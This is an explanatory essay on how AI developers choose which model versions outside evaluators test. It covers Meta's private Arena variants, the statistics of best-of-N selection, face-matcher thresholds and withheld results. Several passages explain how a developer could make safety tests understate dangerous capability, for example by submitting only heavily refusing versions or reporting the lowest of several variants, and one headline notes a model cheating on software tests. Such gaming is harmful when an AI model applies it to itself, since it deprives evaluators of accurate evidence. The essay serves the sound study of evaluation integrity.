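# How developers choose which model versions to submit for external evaluation

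## How a model reaches an outside evaluator

The developer of an AI system usually decides which version an outside evaluator will test. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a new language model from Meta, ranked second on the public leaderboard LMArena, but the public could not download that version. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* report that testers noticed the released model was different, and that Meta acknowledged entering an "experimental chat version".

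An outside evaluator is any body that tests a system it did not build. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tests face recognition software. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks language models by users' votes. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private ones such as METR and Apollo Research test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. A published result describes the submitted version, meaning whatever the developer gave to the evaluator, but it carries the product's name, and most readers will take it to describe the product. The released version, which customers or the public can use, may be a different system.

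### What a model version is

A model version is a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the settings that change how the system behaves. For a language model, these settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the thinking budget (how much reasoning the model may write out before it answers), the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. For a face matcher, the main setting is the match threshold.

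Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of such settings. It traces complaints about the company's coding tool to three changes, none of which touched the weights. One was a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. Weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations with and without individual lines of the prompt, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Another change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which made the model slightly less capable and much faster in Anthropic's own tests. None of the three changes affected the API, through which other companies' programs query the models. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API that month, at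 high effort, would have measured a different version from the one most Claude Code users had.

The software around a model can affect its score more than the prompt does. To work as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks, by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Some settings hardly matter on some tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness of an open model's answers on 198 multiple-choice questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeat runs of a single set-up varied about as much. Some evaluators show the settings in their results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, plots the same model at different reasoning levels as separate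 points.

Face recognition is the clearest example because only one number has to be chosen. A face matcher compares two photographs and returns a similarity score, and the number is the threshold at which a score counts as a match. It determines two error rates. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it. Suppose four same-person pairs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and four different-person pairs score 0.65, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the matcher misses one same-person pair and accepts one different-person pair. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false match, but the matcher then misses two same-person pairs.

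British police have faced the same trade-off. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council about the matcher that forces use to search custody photographs. A higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14% and greatly reduced the system's bias against women, Black people and younger people. Police chiefs dropped the higher threshold a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, the matcher succeeded in over 99% of searches where the right person was in the database, "at the operational setting used by police". But the Home Office would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use, so an outsider cannot tie that figure to a known version.

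A developer preparing a product usually has several versions of it. Variants are versions of the same planned product that exist at the same time and usually differ in late training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in training, and a later checkpoint from the same run may behave differently. An endpoint is a network address where an evaluator's program sends questions and receives answers. The model stays on the operator's computers, and the operator can change its weights or settings without changing the address.

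### What the developer hands over

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), known until 2023 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), measures how well software confirms that two photographs show the same person and how well it finds a person in a large collection. Entry is free and, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, open to any organisation in the world. The developer sends a compiled software library, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) prescribes file names of the form libfrvt_11_acme_000.so, and the final number goes up by one with each new library the developer sends. NIST publishes the results under that name and number. In the one-to-one test, the library turns each photograph into a template, a data file in the developer's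 own format, then compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The library does not have to set a threshold for a match, because NIST calculates error rates across a range of thresholds.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that the trained model stays fixed during testing and that the software may not adapt to NIST's images or contact a server. These rules match how customers almost always run such software, which is exactly as it ships. However, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, the 2021 form for the search test, allows a submission that "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". NIST therefore holds the exact system it tested and can run it again if an error comes to light, but it may not know whether any customer has ever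 used it.

On Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out the rules as of April 2026, lists what a developer can supply: weights that anyone can download, an API endpoint, a public service such as a chatbot app, or an early release on Arena itself. The developer may choose the system prompt. It can also have Arena test unreleased models under anonymous labels and report the scores privately. Unless the weights are open, Arena has no copy of the model and relies on whatever version responds to its requests.

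Safety evaluators that test a model before its release usually work through an endpoint too, which the developer opens to them early. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside testers often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send questions and read the answers but cannot examine the weights or the model's internal workings. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw written reasoning.

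### The developer's four choices

The developer chooses whether to enter a test, which variant to submit, how far to adapt it to the test, and whether to release the same version afterwards. News reports tend not to distinguish these choices, but each can mislead readers on its own, and a rule that stops one from doing so may have no effect on the others.

Suppose a firm sells a single face-matching program. Its own trials show that the program does badly on photographs of faces in profile, so the firm stays out of a public test that includes them, and the published table lacks a low score. The firm has no other version it could have submitted, and customers get the same program it would have entered, with no changes.

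A firm might train four equally good variants of a chatbot and submit them all to an evaluator for private scoring. Their scores would differ by a few points by chance. If the firm then published the highest score and released that variant, the variant would probably score lower on a second run, even though it had not been specially prepared for the test.

A university group has only one model and will submit it however well it performs. The group spends the month before the evaluation training the model on questions in the evaluator's format. The model's score rises by ten points, but it gets no better at the same kind of question in any other format. The group then releases the same model it submitted.

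Another company also has only one model, submits it for evaluation without preparing it for the test, and reports the full score. Six weeks later, it compresses the model's weights to reduce computing costs and sells the smaller model under the same name. The evaluation was sound, but customers are now using a model that the evaluator didn't test.

That company may not have meant to deceive anyone, since developers have ordinary commercial reasons to make a model cheaper to run. Real cases can also involve more than one of these choices. Meta chose at least which variant to submit and what to release, and The Decoder raised the possibility that Meta had also adapted the variant to human voters' tastes.

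### What a developer stands to gain

Developers benefit from a high leaderboard score. Singh and colleagues call Arena the de facto standard for comparing language models, with enormous influence on the press, the industry and academic research. According to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, its rankings also influence funding and product launches. In face recognition, the reward is more direct. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* reports that many public and private buyers treat a NIST evaluation as a minimum requirement or write it into the contract. A supplier that wants those contracts has to enter, and because NIST publishes every result under the supplier's name, the supplier has good reason to submit its strongest software, whether or not that is what it sells.

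A developer can benefit when its model scores low on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model would help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes work on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger protective measures. These measures can mean expensive safeguards or a later release. Governments can also block a model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* mentions that the US government was at that time blocking Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was probably more capable than a predecessor that had already strained METR's tests. The article does not link the block to any test score, so it illustrates only a possible downside of high capability. A developer may also want credit for some dangerous capabilities,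 such as skill at finding software flaws, because they help it sell the model to security teams.

When the evaluator tests the safeguards themselves, a high score again helps the developer, since it supports the case that the model is fit for release. A developer can therefore improve its results on tests of both dangerous capabilities and safeguards by supplying only a version with every refusal and filter in place. That version will decline many of the dangerous questions, which makes it look less capable than it is and raises its safeguards score. The evaluator cannot easily tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version that the developer plans to deploy.

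Developers do not always limit evaluators to the version likely to look safest. OpenAI included the "railfree" version among those it gave METR, and NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, although it gives no count.

### Why evaluators accept the developer's version

Once a product is on sale, an evaluator can get access to it like any other customer, but that is late for safety testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on the public product can hide what the model can do, that usage limits can keep the sample too small, and that any harm may already have begun. Before release, only the developer has copies of the model. Several companies have given outside testers access "voluntarily", as Apollo Research (2026) puts it, and a tester that insists on choosing the version may end up with no model to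 test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

Testing every version would also take too much money and time. NIST limits how often a developer may submit, partly because of the cost of computing, according to Grother and colleagues. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model's rating stabilizes. AISI estimates that its lightest, automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that its most thorough tests take several weeks. Yet Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time is unlikely to ask for a second variant.

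Developers also want to protect trade secrets when they submit a model. Face recognition firms hide their source code by submitting compiled libraries to NIST, which undertakes to protect submissions as proprietary information. Language model developers risk revealing more when they give testers deeper access. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can be enough to reveal details of its architecture, and a tester who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. AISI uses code names for the companies and for each test. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

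Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks with tools other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, access logs and supervised reading rooms. They also think evaluators could study much of a model's inner workings through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The time needed to set up such arrangements is another drawback, and the researchers concede that some companies lack staff who know how to do it.

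## Testing several variants and publishing the best

A developer with several variants of a planned product can have an evaluator score all of them and then publish only the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants. It is easiest on a platform with private testing, where only the developer learns how its unreleased variants scored. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, the published score will usually be too high, just as a student's best mark from ten attempts at an exam overstates their usual mark.

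### The highest of N scores

Every test score includes chance error. On Arena, a model may happen to get voters who like its style, and another thousand votes would give it a slightly different score. The standard error, s, measures the typical size of this error. In about two thirds of repeat tests, a model scores within s of its true score, the score unlimited votes would give it.

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors. Each variant has an 84.1% chance of scoring less than one standard error above its true score. The chance that all ten do so is 0.841^10, or about 18%. The highest-scoring variant therefore has about an 82% chance of scoring more than one standard error above its true score.

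The same reasoning gives the average size of the gain. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one score falls below z, where z counts standard errors above the true score, and let φ(z) be the height of the bell curve at z. The highest of N scores falls below z only if all N do, which has probability Φ(z)^N. The expected highest score, in standard errors, is then

e(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

The integral averages over every score z the best variant might get. N · φ(z) accounts for any one of the N variants scoring z, and Φ(z)^(N−1) is the chance that all the others score less.

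| Variants tested (N) | Expected highest score, in standard errors above the true score | Gain in points if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

The first ten variants produce most of the gain, and the next forty add only about 7 points. Conversely, a developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could submit ten equally capable variants, report the lowest result, and expect it to be 1.54 standard errors too low.

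### Separating luck from real differences

In practice, the variants are not equally good. They may differ in their training data or in the settings of late training, and voters may really prefer some of them. Let t be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, so that t is large when the variants differ a lot. If the true differences and the chance errors are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

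e(N) · √(s² + t²)

On average, t²/(s² + t²) of this lead is real and the remaining s²/(s² + t²) is luck, because the larger source of variation contributes more to a high measured score.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points (t), and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points (s). The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(100 + 225), or about 18 points. The best of 27 variants should score about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, or 36 points. About 25 of those points (225/325, or 69%) reflect a real difference, and the other 11 are luck.

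If the evaluator collected new votes on the winner and counted only those, the 11 points from luck would disappear on average and the 25 would remain. If it added the new votes to the old ones, the 11 points would shrink more slowly, halving each time the total number of votes doubled.

Larger differences between the variants increase the total gain but reduce the part due to luck. With t = 0, the winner's lead is 20 points, all of it luck. With t = 30, the lead is about 63 points, of which only 6 are luck, because a clearly better variant usually wins on merit. A large gain from private testing is therefore not in itself evidence that the published score is wrong.

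"Real" here means only that the winner would keep its lead over the other variants if the same test collected more votes. Customers benefit only if the developer releases that variant and the test rewards what they want.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

To allow for the strength of each model's opponents, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. Each model i has a strength β_i, and the probability that voters prefer model i to model j is

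P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Only the difference between two models' strengths matters. Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each strength β to a more readable scale with the formula 1,000 + (400 / ln 10) · β. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a lead of 100 means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 36, as in the worked example, means winning about 55%. The 11 points due to luck add less than two percentage points to the model's share of votes.

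The method can also compare models that were never paired directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A is 200 points above C and should beat it about 76% of the time. This works only if the comparisons link all the models, directly or through others, and if each model's votes are a representative sample of its performance. Singh and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection violates the second condition, because the published score is the highest of several estimates but the Bradley-Terry model treats it as the only one.

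For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes, 10 after 1,200 and 6.3 after 3,000. The value of s in the worked example is therefore realistic for a model that recently entered the leaderboard.

### Finding the private variants

Arena did not publish the scores of unreleased variants, and it removed their battles from the data it shared with researchers. To find these variants, Singh and colleagues ran an automated browser on the site between January and March 2025, for a total of 5,864 battles at about 150 a day. In each battle, the script asked the two anonymous models who they were and who had trained them, and recorded their answers and code names. It also asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the survey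 should have had almost no effect on the rankings.

On the main leaderboard, the researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. Reka, a smaller company, had one private variant, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. They could not attribute 14 private models to anyone.

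A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence of its maker. One of the variants counted as Meta's, code-named kronus, identified itself in 73 recorded answers, but another, unicorn-engine-4, did so only once. Several experimental models that Arena ran itself answered that OpenAI or Google had trained them, and the researchers had to reassign these by hand. Other companies also build products on Meta's open Llama models, and those products might identify themselves as Llama. The count of 27 could therefore be a few too high. It could also be too low, since a small daily sample can miss variants that rarely appear. In its published reply, Arena disputes many of the paper's claims but not this number.

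The survey ended just before Meta released Llama 4, when Meta had an unusual number of variants to compare. Singh and colleagues say they may have undercounted companies with fewer launches in that period, and they believe the practice began before the survey. Their evidence for this is circumstantial: a Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model regained first place a day later. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models from scratch within a week, but it could easily have two variants ready.

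The lead authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models to voters less often than competing models. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Arena also had an interest in the dispute, because it was defending its own product and companies on the leaderboard help to fund it. In the abstract of the conference version, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Singh and colleagues replace Meta's name with "one provider", which they say tested 27 private variants before one model appeared in second place.

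### How large was the advantage?

Singh and colleagues first estimated the advantage with a simulation. They drew between 1 and 50 scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and the May 2025 revision still contains both figures. They cannot come from the same simulation, because 20 variants should gain more than 10. Dividing each gain by its multiplier gives a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second.

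Arena correctly replied that the researchers had chosen the variance arbitrarily and that this choice alone determined the result. The simulation shows mathematically how the gain grows with the number of variants, but it cannot show how many points Meta or anyone else gained. That depends on how much the true scores of a company's variants differ, and only the company and Arena have those scores.

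The researchers also ran two tests on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's own models, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

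Arena objected that the paper left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies, which Arena had given the researchers. It put the higher score at 1,069, plus or minus 27 points, and the lower one at 1,054, plus or minus about 20, so the intervals overlap by about 30 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 17 points, and a gap of 15 to 17 points is ordinary for two copies of one model.

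Both sides can accept that calculation. Arena is right that the experiment shows no sign of a difference between the copies. Singh and colleagues already knew there was none, and they argued that a developer who may keep the better of two scores gains from chance alone. With a standard error of about 12 points for each copy, the expected gain is about 7 points. That gain may not change a model's rank, because Arena accounts for confidence intervals when it ranks models.

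The 38-point gap between the 32B variants is probably partly real. If their margins of error were about as wide as the smaller model's, the gap was a little more than two standard errors. This pair shows that late variants of the same model can differ by tens of points. But it is only one pair, and the researchers picked it because the two variants had different strengths, so it is too little evidence to estimate t for Cohere, let alone for Meta.

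Arena also estimated the gain from luck. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that starts from real Arena votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to many identical submissions. According to Arena's reply, the best of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar gain of about 14 points, using a standard error of 6.3 points and a multiplier of 2.25. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 in an appendix, but they replace the exact multiplier with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is about a quarter too high for 50 variants.

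The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by only a few points. They also agree that this gain shrinks as votes accumulate, and according to the appendix, it eventually disappears for identical variants. However, one of Arena's assumptions is too favourable. Arena assumes in its technical note that a model has at least 3,000 votes, but wrote in its reply that it used to announce privately tested models after 2,000, counting from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the formula gives a gain of about 15 points for 27 equal variants and 17 for 50.

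### Is choosing the best variant a distortion?

The remaining dispute is about real differences between variants. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues consider 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and calculate a gain of about 56 points after 3,000 votes. The exact multiplier gives about 47 points, of which 43 come from real differences and 4 from luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and stress that more votes would not eliminate it. Arena replies in a technical note that this confuses choosing a better model with random error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

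Arena has the better argument when the customer will use the winning variant. If a company trains 50 variants and sells the one that people like most, the customer benefits from that selection, and a score that excluded its effect would be too low.

The answer changes if the reader wants to compare companies. Suppose company A's variants have an average true score of 1,200 and company B's have an average of 1,215, with s = 10 and t = 15 for both. A tests 27 variants privately and publishes the best, which scores about 1,236 and has a true score of about 1,225. B enters one variant without testing any others and scores about 1,215. After fresh votes remove the luck, A still leads by 10 points. The leaderboard correctly ranks A's product higher, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that A has better training methods. If B had also tested 27 variants, its winner would have had a true score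 of about 1,240. Singh and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation of two model families.

Singh and colleagues write that a company typically ends development with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on Arena can decide which one becomes the product. The variant that Arena's voters prefer may be worse than a rejected candidate at tasks they seldom try. Private testing also brings in more user questions, which a developer can use for training.

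### Who used private testing

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answers that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if there was capacity. Arena says large companies submit more because they develop more models. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

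The Cohere figure is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested private variants on Arena before the study period, and that it entered several as part of their experiments. They had learned about the option only by asking Arena why their model appeared so rarely. Arena says that its policy was public, but in the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, so a smaller developer could have read the earlier rules without realising this.

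The survey found very unequal use of private testing, with 27 variants from one company and none from universities, at a time when the public could not tell how many attempts had gone into a score. It recorded which developers had private variants on the site, not which ones had asked, so it does not show that Arena turned anyone away. Arena replied that its policy has always been to publish results only for publicly available models, which confirms that the losing scores stayed private.

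At the time, Arena offered to label a published score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received another 2,000 votes after its release. For a model with 2,000 votes from before release, the new votes would halve the amount by which luck is expected to inflate its score. Readers could also tell from the label that the developer had tested many variants, though not how many. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. A later section covers Arena's current rules.

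### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

When one model leads another, readers usually can't correct for private testing because the number of hidden variants is secret. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants there could have been before the lead stopped being convincing evidence. The idea resembles psychologist Robert Rosenthal's 1979 "file-drawer" number, the number of unpublished studies with null results needed to overturn a published finding.

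Yang and Chen start with the lead divided by its standard error, which they call z. If the developer tested only one variant, a z above 1.645 would be significant at the 5% level, meaning that a model no better than its rival would get such a lead less than 5% of the time. With hidden variants, z has to be higher to be significant. Of the cases where no variant is better than the rival, Yang and Chen take the worst, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. They then calculate how often the best of k such variants would lead by a given margin.

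How much a developer gains by testing several variants and publishing the best depends on how closely the variants' errors are correlated. On a test with fixed questions, variants of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit one variant, it probably suits them all, so their scores rise together and none gains much on the others. In the extreme case, identical copies give identical answers, so testing 27 of them brings no advantage.

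Yang and Chen split each variant's lead over the rival into a part G that all the variants share and a part that is its own. If ρ is the correlation between any two variants' scores, the chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

P(lead > m) = average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )^k ]

The exponent k plays the same role as the exponent N in the earlier derivation. For a given G, it turns the probability that one variant stays below m into the probability that all k do. As ρ approaches 1, the variants have almost no variation of their own, so k has almost no effect.

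Yang and Chen assume that each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, about the average they measured between models from different developers. For 27 variants, the required z then rises from 1.645 to 2.77 if the correlation between the variants' scores is 0.42, and to 2.31 if it is 0.86. These thresholds match those for about 19 and 5 independent attempts, so correcting for 27 independent attempts would be too strict, but making no correction would be much too lenient.

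Nobody outside the company knows the correlation between variants either, so the hidden-selection sensitivity curve covers a range of assumed values. For each assumed minimum correlation between any two variants, it gives the largest number of hidden variants that would still leave the lead significant. Yang and Chen calculated the curve for the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran with fixed sets of questions. That model led the next one by 2.61 standard errors.

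| Assumed minimum correlation between variants | Hidden variants the lead can survive | The same, after a stricter adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The auditor needs the stricter adjustment because they have to estimate the standard error, and the correlation with the rival, from the winning model's own answers, and the developer's selection may have distorted those estimates too. After this adjustment, the lead would survive 27 hidden variants only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.85. In each public model family that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores, the least correlated pair had a correlation of at most 0.79. The claim is therefore doubtful if there were 27 variants, but there is no evidence that this developer had tested any variants privately. Yang and Chen take the number 27 from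 Meta's tests on Arena and use it only as a reference point.

An auditor could easily reach the wrong verdict by using the wrong estimate of the correlation between versions' scores, because the estimate depends on how the test questions are weighted and sampled. In one experiment, Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and scored them on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90. When they gave each test equal weight, as a leaderboard might, the correlation was only 0.46. GSM8K, being smaller, then contributed 91% of the chance variance in the average score, and the versions agreed much less on it. The leaderboard correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than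 its individual questions, as the random sample.

Most leads on this leaderboard were too small for hidden variants to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models and found that 391 of the leads lacked statistical support even if each developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error. A difference of one place therefore usually carried no information, although the test may still have been able to tell the best models from mediocre ones, since neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to have similar scores. Of the three leads that passed, only one kept its statistical support after a standard correction for 27 attempts that makes no assumption about correlation.

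Hidden variants are more of a problem on Arena than on a fixed test because each variant gets its own voters and questions. Even identical copies can therefore score differently, as the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B did. Yang and Chen fitted the Bradley-Terry model to 135,632 public Arena battles and found that errors in the scores of models from the same developer were nearly uncorrelated. They conclude that each hidden variant on Arena calls for close to the largest possible correction. In their fit, the first-placed model led by 2.47 standard errors, which would be significant if its developer had tested one variant but not if it had tested 27. The experimental Llama 4 variant was in the top ten with a margin of only about one standard error, which would not be significant even if Meta had tested nothing else.

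A lead that fails this test may still be real, since the calculation shows only that luck and selection could have produced it. Yang and Chen also assume that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. Their guarantee no longer holds if the developer uses the private results to train and submit new variants, even when the leaderboard publishes the exact number of variants.

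## Staying out of a test or keeping its result private

A developer with only one model can still influence a table of results by choosing whether the model's score appears in it. The developer can skip the test, withdraw before the evaluator has a result, or have the model tested and keep the result private. These omissions may make the table misleading even if every score in it is accurate.

### How a missing score biases a table

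Suppose five companies sell face matchers that would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a public test. If the two weakest are never entered, the table shows three scores with an average of 80, although the average for all five is 70. The product that scored 70 comes last in the table but is average among the five. A buyer considering the product that would score 50 won't find a result for it.

A company that sees its result before deciding whether to publish can withhold scores lowered by bad luck, which makes the published scores too high on average. Staying out of a test does not distort the remaining scores in this way, because the company decides using only what it already knows about its product. If a product's true score is 70, the standard error is 10 points, and the company publishes only a score above 70, half of its possible results stay private. Those it publishes average 78, because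 chance errors above zero average 0.8 standard errors. Best-of-N selection exploits luck in a similar way, but withholding a result requires only one variant and one test.

The effect of withdrawing from a test depends on what the company has learned by then. A withdrawal because the lead engineer has left has nothing to do with the score, but a company that withdraws after a bad practice run has in effect seen part of its result. The more closely the practice run resembles the real test, the more the withdrawal resembles suppressing a score.

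Outsiders can identify companies that stayed out of a test by comparing its list of entrants with a list of companies that sell models. When a result is kept private, they cannot tell that the test took place unless someone discloses it. Evaluators can also publish results without naming the models. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports that Britain's AISI did this after assessing four leading models. Readers could learn about leading models in general, but not how each of the four performed.

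### Why silence should reveal weakness

An argument from economics implies that missing scores should do little harm. Sanford Grossman, in a paper on warranties, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each argued in 1981 that buyers will take silence as a sign of weakness, which pushes almost every seller to disclose. This assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers know the seller has a result it could disclose, and that sellers can prove their results, so they can withhold a result but cannot get away with lying about it.

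Suppose three developers have scores of 90, 60 and 30, and buyers know the three scores but not which developer has which. If all three stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, 60, for each, so the developer with 90 is better off publishing and does. Buyers then know that the two silent developers have 60 and 30, and assume 45 for each. The developer with 60 now publishes too, because buyers would otherwise assume its score is 15 points lower than it is. Only one silent developer is left, and buyers can work out that its score is 30. Economists call this unravelling.

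If scores couldn't be verified, the developer that scored 30 could claim a 90, and buyers would learn to ignore all such claims. Costs can also stop the unravelling partway. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points, the one that scored 90 still publishes because it gains 30, but the one that scored 60 stays silent because it would gain only 15. Buyers then value both silent developers' products at 45, which undervalues the product that scored 60 and overvalues the one that scored 30.

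When buyers can't tell whether a developer has taken a test, a developer with a low score can benefit from keeping it private. Suppose scores of 90, 60 and 30 are equally common, but only half of all developers have taken the test, and the rest cannot prove that they haven't. Tested developers with 90 or 60 publish their scores. The silent group then contains three untested developers, whose products would average 60, for every tested developer with 30. Buyers should therefore value a silent developer's product at 52.5, which is 22.5 points more than if the developer had published a score of 30.

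### How well the premises fit AI tests

NIST's face recognition tests satisfy the first premise, because NIST runs the software and publishes the scores itself. A company's own accuracy figures satisfy it only if an outsider can repeat the test. Face recognition firms also give up fairly little by disclosing their results, since entry is free and they don't have to hand over their source code or, according to IAPP's *This little-known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence*, their training data.

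Safety tests of language models are a greater burden on the developer because they take up staff time and create a risk of leaks, as Charnock and colleagues describe. A developer that stays silent may therefore have a good model and a risk-averse legal department. Buyers also often don't know that a test took place, and that is when a developer gains most from hiding a bad result.

Even when all the premises hold, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which a sender could report private information to a receiver or say nothing. Senders disclosed good results and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An earlier version of the paper (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that receivers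 judged better when shown how often senders with each score had disclosed it. Professional buyers may be warier than laboratory volunteers, but they seldom get such feedback because withheld test results usually stay private.

Strong performers can also choose to stay silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research by Luca and Smith showing that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found something similar for restaurants' hygiene ratings. A company with a strong reputation may have little to gain from another good score, and a buyer who took its silence as a sign of poor quality would be wrong.

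The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good, which may not be so for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

### Amazon and the NIST test

Amazon kept Rekognition, its cloud-based face recognition service, out of NIST's tests while selling it to police. Anybody could see that Amazon was missing from NIST's published results, so this should have been a good case for unravelling.

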